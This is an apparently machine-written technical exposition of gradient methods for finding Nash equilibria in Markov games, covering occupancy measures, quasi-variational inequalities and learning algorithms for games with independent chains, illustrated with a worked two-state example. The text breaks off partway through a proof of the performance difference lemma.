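# Computing Nash equilibria of Markov games by gradient methods over occupancy measures and policies

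## Markov games, Nash equilibria and occupancy measures

A Markov game, or stochastic game, models several decision-makers who act repeatedly in an environment that their actions change. At every step the environment is in one of finitely many states. The players choose actions simultaneously, and these actions together determine each player's payoff and the probability of each possible next state. The model reduces to a Markov decision process, the basic model of reinforcement learning, when there is only one player, and to a one-shot game when there is only one state and no future. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the model for two players with opposed interests, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, had in mind n firms that compete for a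 market period after period, where the next period's market depends partly on chance and partly on the firms' current actions.

The usual solution concept is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Gradient methods search for one by having each player repeatedly adjust its policy a little in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. This provably leads close to an equilibrium in some classes of Markov games, but may not in others. Where it does, the number of steps needed depends on the number of players, states and actions, on how far ahead the players look, and on how sharply one player's gradient changes when the others change their policies.

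### The model

A Markov game has n players and S states, and player i has Aᵢ actions. The first state has distribution μ. If the players take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s, player i receives a reward rᵢ(s,a) between 0 and 1, and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s,a).

A stationary policy πᵢ gives the probability πᵢ(aᵢ|s) that player i takes action aᵢ in state s, regardless of the time step or what happened earlier. The players randomise independently, so the joint action a has probability π(a|s) = π₁(a₁|s) ⋯ πₙ(aₙ|s). The symbol π denotes the profile of all players' policies, and π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of everyone except player i.

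Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, player i's value is the expected discounted total

Vᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀,a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁,a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂,a₂) + … ],

which lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The upper limit also serves as a rough measure of the horizon: at γ = 0.9 it is ten steps. Some authors multiply values by (1−γ), so that they lie between 0 and 1 like the rewards. This normalised value ranks policies in the same order, but the choice does affect published constants, since a gain of 0.01 on the normalised scale is a gain of 0.1 on the other when γ = 0.9.

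A third convention drops discounting and lets the game stop with positive probability after every step. Shapley's original model uses this convention, as does *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023). If the stopping probability is always 1−γ, the game reaches step t with probability γᵗ, and the expected total rewards equal the discounted ones.

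### A game with two states

Consider a game with two states, G (good) and B (bad), and two players who each choose C or D at every step. Each player earns 1 per step in G and 0 in B. From G, the game stays in G if both play C and moves to B otherwise. From B, it returns to G with probability 1/2, whatever the players do. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, and play starts in either state with equal probability.

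Actions in B have no effect, so the only relevant features of a profile are p₁ and p₂, the probabilities with which the players choose C in G. The players have identical interests, so any difficulty they face is one of coordination.

### Occupancy measures

To compute a player's value it is enough to know how much discounted time play spends in each state with each joint action. The joint occupancy measure records exactly this:

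λ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor (1−γ) makes the entries of λ sum to one. Summing λ(s,a) over joint actions gives d(s), the discounted share of time spent in state s. The normalised value is the average of rewards weighted by λ, (1−γ)Vᵢ = Σ λ(s,a) rᵢ(s,a), which is linear in λ. As a function of policies, the value is in general not concave, even with one player, so the standard guarantees for maximising concave functions do not apply directly.

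Only some distributions over states and actions can arise from play. To see which, separate the first step from the rest. The first step contributes (1−γ)μ(s) to the time in s. At any later step, play has arrived in s from some state s′ by way of some joint action a′ one step earlier, and the delay of one step costs a factor γ. Hence, for every state s,

Σₐ λ(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) λ(s′,a′).

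These S linear equations, together with λ ≥ 0, are the flow constraints. Summing the equations over all states gives m = (1−γ) + γm, where m is the total of λ, so λ sums to one. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, omit the factor (1−γ) from the single-player version, so their measures sum to 1/(1−γ).

In the two-state game the constraint for G reads

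d(G) = 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.9 · [ p₁p₂ d(G) + 0.5 (1 − d(G)) ].

The first term is the even start. In the bracket, play either stays in G because both players chose C, or returns from B with probability 1/2. Solving for d(G) gives

d(G) = 0.5 / (1.45 − 0.9 p₁p₂).

Because the reward is 1 in G and 0 in B, this is also each player's normalised value. It is 0.345 when both always play D, 0.408 when both toss a fair coin, and 0.909 when both always play C.

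An occupancy measure also determines the policy behind it. Dividing the time spent on an action in a state by all the time spent in that state gives

π(a|s) = λ(s,a) / Σ_b λ(s,b).

The formula fails only in states that play never reaches, where the denominator is zero and the policy does not affect the value. If μ gives every state positive probability, there are no such states, because d(s) is at least (1−γ)μ(s). Stationary policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one on the reachable states, as Belomestny and colleagues note for the single-player case.

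With several players, the flow constraints on λ allow occupancy measures that independent players cannot produce. The constraints are linear, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. In the two-state game, if we average the occupancy measures of "both always play C" and "both always play D", the formula gives a joint policy that plays (C,C) in G with probability 0.725 and (D,D) with probability 0.275. Players who randomise independently cannot do this, because if (C,C) and (D,D) both have positive probability, so do (C,D) and (D,C). The flow constraints therefore describe what a team with a shared random signal could achieve.

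The per-player occupancy measure λᵢ(s,aᵢ) is the discounted share of time in which the state is s and player i takes action aᵢ. It equals d(s)πᵢ(aᵢ|s), so dividing it by d(s) recovers the policy. For example, at p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, player 1 spends a share 0.408 of the discounted time in G and a share 0.204 playing C in G, which gives πᵢ(C|G) = 0.204/0.408 = 0.5 for i = 1. The per-player measure has S·Aᵢ entries, while the joint measure has S·A₁A₂⋯Aₙ.

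Per-player measures also satisfy flow constraints, but the coefficients in player i's constraints depend on the other players' policies, π₋ᵢ. Once those policies are fixed, player i faces a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are averages of P(s′|s,a) over the others' random actions. In the two-state game, if player 2 always plays D, d(G) is 0.345 whatever player 1 does. If player 2 always plays C, player 1 can achieve any d(G) from 0.345 to 0.909.

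### Nash equilibria and the Nash gap

The Nash gap of a profile π is the most that any player can gain by changing policy alone:

gap(π) = maxᵢ max_{πᵢ′} [ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

A profile is a Nash equilibrium if its gap is zero and an ε-Nash equilibrium if its gap is at most ε. The inner maximum ranges only over stationary policies, but allowing other policies would not increase it. Against stationary opponents, a player faces a Markov decision process, which always has a stationary optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions. A proposed equilibrium is therefore easy to check by solving one such process for each player, for instance by linear programming, and comparing the optimal values with the current ones.

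The two-state game has exactly two equilibria, (p₁,p₂) = (1,1) and (0,0). At (1,1), a player who lowers its own probability of C lowers p₁p₂ and therefore the value. At (0,0), p₁p₂ stays zero if only one player deviates, so neither player can change the value alone. There are no other equilibria because if either player plays C in G with positive probability, the other's only best response is to always play C, and then the first player does best to always play C as well.

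The table lists normalised values for three profiles. The last column is the Nash gap under the even start, on the same scale.

| (p₁, p₂) | Start in G | Start in B | Even start | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.379 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.449 | 0.367 | 0.408 | 0.092 |
| (1, 1) | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.909 | 0 |

The gap in the middle row comes from one player switching to playing C with probability 1, which raises p₁p₂ to 0.5 and the value to exactly 0.5.

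A profile can have a small gap and still give a poor outcome. If both players choose C in G with probability 0.01, the normalised gap is about 0.002, so the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium at ε = 0.01, although its value is barely above the worst possible. An algorithm guaranteed to converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium could therefore end at this profile.

### Equilibria that hold from every state

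The definition above depends on μ, and an equilibrium for one initial distribution need not be one for another. Consider a variant of the two-state game that always starts in G and returns from B to G with probability 1/2 if player 1 plays C in B, and probability 0 otherwise. If both players choose C in G and player 1 chooses D in B, play never leaves G, both players earn the maximum, and neither can gain by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the game somehow entered B, player 1's policy would keep it there forever.

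A Markov perfect equilibrium excludes such cases. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, define it as a profile in which no player can gain from any starting state, and its ε-approximate version as one in which no such gain exceeds ε. This stronger notion matters when disturbances can push a system into states its designers thought very unlikely. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, give the examples of a sudden congestion spike in a network and a robot that drifts off its planned path.

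If μ gives every state positive probability, the two notions coincide. A player's best response in a Markov decision process can be chosen to be optimal from every state. The gain from switching to it under μ is the average of the gains from each starting state s, weighted by μ(s), and none of these gains is negative. If the average is zero, every gain is zero. If the average is at most ε, the gain from state s is at most ε/μ(s), so in the two-state game, where each state has initial probability 1/2, an ε-Nash equilibrium is at worst a 2ε-approximate Markov perfect equilibrium. This bound is weaker in a game with thousands of states, some of them with tiny initial probability. Barakat and colleagues state the exact version, with ε = 0, for a wider class of games whose payoffs need not be sums of rewards.

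Stationary equilibria exist in every finite discounted Markov game. Shapley proved this for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and his proof also gives a way to compute them. Kalogiannis (2021) works through it in the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games*. The method starts with any guess of the game's value from each state. For each state, it builds a payoff table whose entries are the immediate payoff plus the expected guessed value of the next state, and solves this table as a one-shot zero-sum game. The values of these one-shot games form the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most δ in every state, their successors differ by at most (1−s)δ, where s is the smallest stopping probability; with discounting, the factor is γ instead of 1−s. The guesses therefore converge to the same values from any starting point, and the optimal mixed actions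 in the tables built from those values form optimal stationary policies.

This argument fails for n players with arbitrary interests, because a one-shot game between them can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and so may have no single value. Fink instead uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For any profile x, the policies that are best responses to x in every state form a closed convex set, and this set varies with x in a way that meets the theorem's conditions. Some profile is therefore a best response to itself. This equilibrium is Markov perfect because the best responses are best from every state. Fink's players minimise discounted costs, each with its own discount factor, but the same proof works for rewards. Barakat and colleagues prove existence with Brouwer's simpler theorem.

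Unlike Shapley's argument, Fink's gives no procedure for finding the equilibrium. Shapley's procedure does not simply extend to general Markov games, since Deng and colleagues cite a result of Zinkevich and colleagues that no method of the value-iteration type finds stationary equilibria in them. An efficient method of any kind is unlikely to exist for these games, so positive results concern special classes.

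### Variational inequalities and gradient steps

The pseudo-gradient v(π) is the vector formed by concatenating the gradients of each player's own value with respect to its own policy. Because these are gradients of different functions, v is not in general the gradient of any single function, and following it need not increase any function.

The natural language for such vector fields is that of variational inequalities. Given a convex set X and a map F that assigns a vector to each point of X, the problem is to find a point x* in X such that

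⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in X.

For Markov games over policies, X is the set of all profiles and F is −v. The inequality then means that no player can raise its value to first order by a permitted change of policy. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies it. In the two-state game, the inequality holds at (1,1) because both players' derivatives with respect to their own probability of C are positive and the probabilities cannot go above 1. It holds at (0,0) because both derivatives are zero. The converse, that every solution is a Nash equilibrium, does not follow from the first-order condition alone, because that condition concerns only small changes and a larger change might still raise a player's value.

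A gradient step can lead out of X, for instance to a negative probability. Projection repairs this by moving to the nearest point of X in Euclidean distance. The basic method is therefore

π ← Proj( π + η v(π) ),

with step size η > 0. The policy set consists of a separate probability simplex for each player and state, so the projection splits into small independent problems and each player can carry out its own. A profile stays put under this update exactly when it solves the variational inequality. This follows from the geometry of projection: x* is the nearest point of X to y exactly when ⟨y − x*, x − x*⟩ ≤ 0 for all x in X, and substituting y = x* − ηF(x*) turns one condition into the other.

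How large η can be depends on how quickly F changes. F has Lipschitz constant L if ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in X, in some stated norm. The smoothness constant of a function is the Lipschitz constant of its gradient. After a move of length δ, the gradient may differ from the one the player computed by up to Lδ. For a single function with smoothness constant L, gradient ascent with a step size of at most 1/L never lowers the function. A large L therefore requires small steps, which increases the number of steps needed.

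The iteration complexity of a method is the number of steps that suffices to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, as a function of ε and the size of the game. It also depends on whether values are normalised. Suppose c/ε² steps suffice for a gap of ε in normalised value. A gap of ε in unnormalised value is a gap of (1−γ)ε in normalised value, so the same bound gives c/((1−γ)²ε²) steps, which is a hundred times as many when γ = 0.9.

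Gradient methods suit these games because each player can update from its own gradient. The derivative of player i's value with respect to the probability of an action in a state depends on how often play visits that state and on the action's average return against the others' current policies. Player i can estimate both from sampled play without knowing the others' rewards or policies, and all players can update at the same time. They also do not need to list the joint actions. Ten players with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions in every state, but their policies together contain 50 probabilities per state. For games in which one common function tracks every player's gains, Barakat and colleagues prove a bound on the number of steps that grows with the sum of the players' action counts, whereas treating the group as a single decision-maker would give a bound that grows with the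 product.

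## The equilibrium problem written over occupancy measures

When a player's opponents keep their policies fixed, the player can find a best response by solving a linear programme over occupancy measures. An equilibrium solves all n players' programmes at once. But each player's constraints depend on the other players' policies, so most Markov games have no fixed set of occupancy measures on which to take gradient steps.

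### A best response as a linear programme

Fix π₋ᵢ. Averaging rewards and transition probabilities over the other players' random actions gives r̄ᵢ(s,aᵢ) and P̄ᵢ(s′|s,aᵢ). Player i's best responses are the solutions of

maximise Σ_{s,aᵢ} r̄ᵢ(s,aᵢ) λᵢ(s,aᵢ)

subject to λᵢ ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

Σ_{aᵢ} λᵢ(s,aᵢ) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,aᵢ′} P̄ᵢ(s|s′,aᵢ′) λᵢ(s′,aᵢ′).

The objective is player i's normalised value, and the constraints define a polytope Λᵢ(π₋ᵢ), a bounded region with flat sides. Because the objective is linear, it attains its maximum at a corner of the polytope. With S equations, a corner has at most S non-zero entries, and if μ gives every state positive probability, each state has at least one of them. A corner therefore uses exactly one action per state, so some best response is deterministic.

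In the two-state game, let x and y be the shares of time that player 1 spends playing C and D in G. The constraint for G reduces to

(1.45 − 0.9p₂) x + 1.45 y = 0.5.

This is a line segment. One end is (0, 0.345), where player 1 always plays D. The other end, where player 1 always plays C, has y = 0 and x = 0.5/(1.45 − 0.9p₂), which grows from 0.345 at p₂ = 0 to 0.909 at p₂ = 1. The objective x + y, the time spent in G, is constant along the segment when p₂ = 0 and largest at the "always C" end when p₂ > 0.

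The linear programme can also include side constraints. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, describe how earlier work used the programme for finite games in which each player must keep a second discounted payoff above some level. This requirement adds one linear inequality in λᵢ. Mapping each profile of occupancy measures to the players' optimal responses gives a correspondence whose fixed points are equilibria. Like Fink's proof, this fixed-point argument shows that equilibria exist but doesn't give a method for finding one.

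### Feasible sets that move

Putting the n programmes together gives a variational inequality with an unusual feasible set. Let Λ(λ) be the product of the polytopes Λᵢ(π₋ᵢ), where π₋ᵢ are the policies behind the other players' measures. Let F have components Fᵢ = −r̄ᵢ. The problem is to find λ* in Λ(λ*) such that

⟨F(λ*), λ − λ*⟩ ≥ 0 for every λ in Λ(λ*).

The feasible set depends on the candidate λ* itself, so this is a quasi-variational inequality. Its solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria. The inequality splits into one condition per player, each requiring λᵢ* to maximise a linear function over player i's polytope. The first-order condition guarantees a global maximum for a linear function, but not for the value as a function of policies.

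The drawback is that each player's feasible set of occupancy measures now depends on the other player's policy. In the two-state game, player 1's segments for p₂ = 0 and p₂ = 1 share only the point (0, 0.345). If both players always play C, player 1's measure is (0.909, 0). If player 2 then switches to D, that measure becomes impossible, and player 1's unchanged policy produces (0.345, 0) instead. The usual convergence proofs for projected gradient steps use the distance to a solution inside one fixed set, so they do not carry over directly. Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, regard the quasi-variational inequality as an unnecessary complication for their two-player games. They take gradient steps over policies, because each player's feasible set of policies is independent of the other's, and use occupancy measures only to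 regularise the objective.

Working with the joint occupancy measure λ(s,a) instead gives fixed flow constraints, but the set of joint measures that independent players can reach is not convex. For example, the average of "both always C" and "both always D" requires correlated play. The set of reachable pairs of per-player measures is not convex either. In the averaged pair for this example, each player spends 0.627 of the time in G and plays C there with probability 0.725, but two players who independently play C in G with that probability spend only 0.512 of the time there. Many methods for variational inequalities output the average of their iterates, which in a game like this may describe play that independent players cannot produce.

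When all players share one reward, they can still optimise over the joint polytope. The linear programme has a deterministic solution, which the players can carry out independently because any deterministic joint policy splits into one policy per player. In the two-state game, the programme gives (1,1). However, it has S·A₁A₂⋯Aₙ variables, and players with different rewards have no single objective to maximise.

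### Games with fixed feasible sets

If no action affects the transitions, the polytopes are fixed. The time d(s) spent in each state is then constant, and player i chooses only how to divide it among actions. The game reduces to S separate one-shot games, weighted by d(s).

With a single controller, say player 1, the transition probabilities are P(s′|s,a₁), and player 1's polytope is fixed. The other players' polytopes still move, because player 1 determines how much time they have in each state. Using policies for those players removes the problem. The normalised value

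(1−γ)Vᵢ = Σ_{s,a} rᵢ(s,a) λ₁(s,a₁) π₂(a₂|s) ⋯ πₙ(aₙ|s)

is linear in each player's own variable, and every variable ranges over a fixed convex set. The result is an ordinary variational inequality in mixed variables, for a class of games in which Anagnostides and colleagues study optimistic gradient methods.

The third case is a game with independent chains. Each player i has its own state sᵢ, which takes one of Sᵢ values and moves to sᵢ′ with probability Pᵢ(sᵢ′|sᵢ,aᵢ), so no other player's actions affect it. The players interact through rewards, which may depend on everyone's states and actions. *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2022) gives the example of households with solar panels and batteries. A household's state is its stored energy, which depends on its own consumption and weather. Its reward depends on the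 price of grid electricity, which depends on how much all the households buy. Players see only their own states, so a policy has the form πᵢ(aᵢ|sᵢ). If there are ten players, each with eight states and eight actions, the game has more than a billion joint states, but each player's occupancy measure has only 64 entries.

### The payoff and its operator under independent chains

Etesami uses the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. The share λᵢ(sᵢ,aᵢ) is then the long-run proportion of time, and the flow constraints lose their μ term:

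Σ_{aᵢ} λᵢ(sᵢ′,aᵢ) = Σ_{sᵢ,aᵢ} Pᵢ(sᵢ′|sᵢ,aᵢ) λᵢ(sᵢ,aᵢ), with entries that sum to one.

No other player's policy appears here, so the polytope is fixed. At any time t the players' states are independent, and the probability of a joint state and action is a product with one factor per player. If every chain settles down, the factor for player j converges to λⱼ(sⱼ,aⱼ). Player i's average reward is therefore

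Vᵢ(λ) = Σ_{s,a} rᵢ(s,a) λ₁(s₁,a₁) ⋯ λₙ(sₙ,aₙ) = ⟨λᵢ, vᵢ(λ₋ᵢ)⟩,

where the entry of vᵢ for (sᵢ,aᵢ) is the average of rᵢ over the other players' measures. This function is multilinear: it is linear in each λⱼ when the rest are fixed. The operator is F = −(v₁, …, vₙ), and the solutions of its variational inequality are exactly the equilibria.

The formula does not hold exactly for discounted rewards, because the time average of a product generally differs from the product of the time averages. Suppose two players both start in state 0 and alternate between states 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, each player spends a discounted share 0.526 of the time in state 0. The product of the two shares is 0.277, but the players are in state 0 together for a discounted share of 0.526.

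The error is small when the starting states quickly stop affecting the chains. Etesami assumes that under every policy, one step multiplies the distance between any two distributions of a player's state by at most e^(−1/τ), where τ is the mixing time. Summing these distances over time shows that the normalised discounted value differs from the average reward by at most n(1−γ)(1+τ). For two players and τ = 5, this bound is 0.012 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9 it is 1.2, which is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1 because they can't differ by more than 1.

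The Lipschitz constant of F follows from the same formula. Each entry of vᵢ is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so changing the other players' measures from λⱼ to λⱼ′ alters it by at most half the sum of ‖λⱼ − λⱼ′‖₁ over j ≠ i. Converting to Euclidean norms with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

L ≤ ½ (S₁A₁ + … + SₙAₙ).

For the ten players above, L is at most 320. The bound grows with the sum of the players' individual sizes and contains neither 1/(1−γ) nor τ.

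The horizon has not vanished from the problem. It enters when players translate between policies and occupancy measures. Let dᵢ and dᵢ′ be the long-run state distributions under policies πᵢ and πᵢ′. Their difference after one step is at most e^(−1/τ) times their difference before it, plus the change caused directly by the new policy. Solving for the difference gives

‖dᵢ − dᵢ′‖₁ ≤ max_{sᵢ} ‖πᵢ(·|sᵢ) − πᵢ′(·|sᵢ)‖₁ / (1 − e^(−1/τ)),

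and the factor 1/(1 − e^(−1/τ)) is at most 1 + τ. For normalised discounted measures the same argument gives a factor γ/(1−γ). Kalogiannis and colleagues state a Euclidean constant with a second power of the horizon, √S(A₁+A₂)/(1−γ)², for the map from two players' policies to their normalised joint occupancy measure. For the way back, from one player's measure to its policy, the constant is 2/((1−γ) minₛ μ(s)). A method that works directly with occupancy measures avoids these factors in its operator, but a player must still turn its measure into a policy in order to act, and must wait for its chain to settle before its observed rewards reflect that policy.

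### Monotonicity and variational stability

The problem can be hard even with a fixed feasible set and a modest Lipschitz constant. If every player has only one state, λᵢ is a mixed strategy and the game is a matrix game with arbitrary payoffs. Etesami concludes that finding an equilibrium under independent chains is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of problems for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

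The standard assumption that makes variational inequalities tractable is monotonicity:

⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 for all x and y in the feasible set.

Games with multilinear payoffs are rarely monotone. For example, suppose two players in a one-state game each earn 1 if both play C and 0 otherwise. If pᵢ is the probability that player i plays C, then F(p₁, p₂) = −(p₂, p₁). Monotonicity requires ⟨F(p) − F(q), p − q⟩ to be nonnegative for all p and q, but it is −2 for p = (1,1) and q = (0,0).

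For a general two-player matrix game with payoff matrices R₁ and R₂, let δᵢ be the difference between player i's strategies in two profiles. The inner product in the monotonicity condition is then −δ₁ᵀ(R₁+R₂)δ₂. Reversing δ₁ reverses its sign, so the game can be monotone only if the inner product is zero for all permitted differences. This happens when R₁+R₂ is a function of the first player's action plus a function of the second player's action. Zero-sum games meet this condition, but a generic matrix game does not.

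Variational stability is a different assumption. It requires a unique equilibrium λ* with

⟨F(λ), λ − λ*⟩ ≥ 0 for every feasible λ, with equality only at λ*.

The inequality alone is the Minty condition. *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (Qin and Etesami, 2023) describes stability as a relaxation of monotonicity, and some non-monotone games are stable. In a prisoner's dilemma, for instance, defection is strictly better whatever the other player does, so the inner product is positive everywhere except at mutual defection.

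For multilinear payoffs, though, the clause "equality only at λ*" is restrictive. If player i alone moves away from λ*, the inner product reduces to the payoff that player i loses by moving. This loss is positive for every such move only if λᵢ* is the unique best response. A best response solves a linear programme, and if the solution is unique, it lies at a corner. A stable equilibrium must therefore be deterministic. Matching pennies, the standard zero-sum game in which both players must randomise, is not variationally stable because the inner product is zero at every profile. Convergence theorems that assume variational stability thus exclude every game whose only equilibria are mixed.

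### Dual averaging with known transitions

Etesami's algorithm assumes that each player knows its own transition probabilities and observes only its own states, actions and rewards. Player i first chooses a small floor δᵢ and keeps every entry of λᵢ at or above it, so that it continues to try every action. Play then proceeds in batches:

1. Player i converts its current measure λᵢ into a policy and uses this policy for the whole batch.
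2. It ignores the first d steps, which gives all the chains time to settle. The batch then runs until every player has visited each of its own states at least once.
3. At the first visit to each state after the waiting period, player i divides the reward it receives by the probability of the action it took. It enters the result in a vector Rᵢ and leaves the entries of untried actions at zero.
4. It adds ηRᵢ to a running score Yᵢ, where η is the step size, and chooses the measure that maximises ⟨λᵢ, Yᵢ⟩ − hᵢ(λᵢ) over its restricted polytope.

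Dividing by the action's probability compensates for the batches in which player i takes a different action. Each entry of Rᵢ therefore has the correct expected value, up to an error of e^(−d/τ), where τ is the mixing time. A batch lasts about τ maxᵢ Sᵢ steps on average, up to logarithmic factors. The strongly convex function hᵢ keeps the new measure from jumping to a corner of the polytope. If hᵢ is half the squared Euclidean norm, step 4 projects the accumulated score onto the polytope, whereas an ordinary projected gradient step would start from the latest measure.

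Etesami measures progress with the Nikaido–Isoda function,

Ψ(θ,λ) = Σᵢ [ Vᵢ(θᵢ, λ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(λ) ],

the sum of the players' gains when each of them separately switches from λᵢ to θᵢ. If no θ makes Ψ(θ,λ) exceed ε, then λ is an ε-Nash equilibrium. For arbitrary rewards, Etesami proves a polynomial bound on the number of batches after which the average of Ψ(θ,λ) over the iterates is small for every fixed θ. This is a finite-time guarantee, but not one of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose play in matching pennies cycles through the four deterministic profiles, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Each player earns 1/2 on average and would earn 1/2 with any fixed action, so the averaged quantity is zero. Yet in every one of the four profiles the loser could gain 1 by switching. The result is therefore compatible with PPAD-hardness.

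A Nash guarantee needs an assumption on the rewards. Etesami uses social concavity: some positively weighted sum of the payoffs is concave in λ, and each player's payoff is convex in the other players' measures. Two-player zero-sum games satisfy it. Under this condition the average of the iterates is an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1−α after a number of batches of order

( (n/(αε)) Σᵢ SᵢAᵢ/δᵢ )^(2/(1−2β)).

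Here β > 0 comes from the step sizes, which fall as k^(−1/2−β) over batches k, so the exponent can be brought close to 2. Averaging is valid because the polytopes are fixed and convex, unlike in the two-state game.

The dependence on ε is worse than it appears in the formula, because a smaller ε may require a smaller floor δᵢ. Replacing step 4 with mirror descent based on relative entropy removes δᵢ from the bound and leaves only a logarithmic dependence on the number of states. However, the new bound is for the expected average measure, which no single run of the algorithm produces.

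Etesami also claims that any game in which a positively weighted sum of the rewards is constant becomes socially concave after a change of variables to the logarithms of the measures. This claim is doubtful. The flow constraints are linear in λᵢ, but the logarithms of the feasible measures do not form a convex set, so averaging them can lead outside the feasible set. Moreover, any two-player matrix game becomes a game of this kind if we add a third player with a single action and the reward (2 − r₁ − r₂)/2. A polynomial bound for the whole family would therefore apply to all two-player matrix games, which would be very surprising.

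In simulations of the household energy market, with eight storage levels, eight consumption levels and either two or five players, average rewards levelled off within about 2,000 batches. Each batch included a waiting period of 500 steps, so 2,000 batches took at least a million steps. Because the simulations tracked rewards and not the Nash gap, the levelling off is consistent with reaching an equilibrium but does not establish that the players reached one.

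### Unknown transitions

A player that does not know Pᵢ cannot compute its own polytope. Qin and Etesami handle this by extending the occupancy measure to triples qᵢ(sᵢ,aᵢ,sᵢ′), the share of time in which player i is in sᵢ, takes aᵢ and moves to sᵢ′. Such a measure encodes both a policy and transition probabilities, and each player estimates the transition probabilities while improving its policy.

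Each episode lasts until every player has tried every action in each of its own states. During the episode, player i keeps its policy fixed and counts its transitions. From the counts it computes estimated transition probabilities and a confidence set, which contains all transition probabilities within a margin of the estimates. The margin shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of observations. Player i then takes a mirror descent step from its current qᵢ in the direction of the observed rewards, restricting the result to measures whose implied transitions lie in the confidence set. The players need a shared signal to mark the end of each episode.

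For arbitrary rewards, Qin and Etesami again bound the averaged Nikaido–Isoda gap in finite time. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes is at most of the order of the larger of

(Σᵢ Sᵢ)² / ((1 − e^(−1/τ))² ε²) and (Σᵢ AᵢSᵢ²)² / ε².

The first expression grows roughly as τ². It comes from the sensitivity factor derived above. An error in the estimated transitions produces an error in long-run state shares up to 1/(1 − e^(−1/τ)) times as large.

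Convergence to a Nash equilibrium requires variational stability, and here the guarantee is only asymptotic. With high probability the policies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, where ε reflects the exploration floor, but the theorem does not bound the number of episodes needed. The shorter published version, *Learning ϵ-Nash Equilibrium Stationary Policies in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Qin and Etesami, 2024), contains only this asymptotic result and notes that the analysis would not extend to games without independent chains, because it relies on the multilinear payoff formula.

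*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) removes the episodes and the signal. After every step, each player divides the reward it just received by its current estimate of the time spent on that state and action, and takes a mirror descent step with the result. It recomputes its confidence set only when the number of visits to some state-action pair reaches a power of two. The feasible set therefore changes only a logarithmic number of times, and between changes the policy moves slowly enough for the analysis to compare actual play with play under a frozen policy.

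The finite-time result holds for arbitrary rewards. After T steps, no player could have gained more than about C/√T per step by using one fixed policy throughout, apart from a small loss due to the exploration floor. The policies played therefore form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over profiles from which no player gains by committing to a single policy. The constant C is polynomial in the number of players and the sizes of their own state and action sets, but its leading term contains 1/(κ²δ³), where κ is roughly 1/τ and δ is the smallest floor.

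The theorem also requires T to be at least 256·S³AH⁴/δ⁴, where S and A are the largest numbers of states and actions any one player has, and H is the longest expected time a player needs to visit all its states. With eight states, eight actions and the floor of 1/1280 from the 2022 simulations, T must be more than 10²¹ steps, even if H takes its smallest possible value of 7. The bound is polynomial, but it isn't useful for estimating running times at this scale.

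For a Nash equilibrium, Etesami again assumes variational stability and uses decreasing step sizes. The policies then converge without averaging to an approximate equilibrium with high probability, but the theorem again gives no rate. Across the three algorithms, the only finite-time Nash guarantee requires social concavity, which for two players means the game is essentially zero-sum.

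## The equilibrium problem written over policies

The feasible set of policies is a fixed product of simplices, so the difficulty lies in the payoffs. Against fixed opponents, a player's value is linear in its occupancy measure but not in its policy. In the two-state game with p₂ = 0.5, for example, player 1's normalised value is 0.5/(1.45 − 0.45p₁), which is convex in p₁. The gradient therefore underestimates what player 1 can gain from a large change. If play reaches every state, however, a zero gradient still rules out a large gain, which is not true of non-concave functions in general.

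### The performance difference lemma

Fix a profile π, and let Vᵢ(s) be player i's value when play starts in s. Let Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) be its expected value if it takes action aᵢ in s and then follows πᵢ, averaged over the other players' actions. The advantage of an action is advᵢ(s,aᵢ) = Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) − Vᵢ(s). In every state, the advantages average to zero under πᵢ, because Vᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ(s,aᵢ).

Suppose player i alone switches to πᵢ′. Let π′ be the new profile and d′ its state visits. The performance difference lemma gives the exact change in value:

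Vᵢ(π′) − Vᵢ(π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d′(s) Σ_{aᵢ} πᵢ′(aᵢ|s) advᵢ(s,aᵢ).

To prove it, let play follow π′ and add up the terms

γᵗ [ rᵢ(sₜ,aₜ) + γVᵢ(sₜ₊₁) − Vᵢ(sₜ) ]

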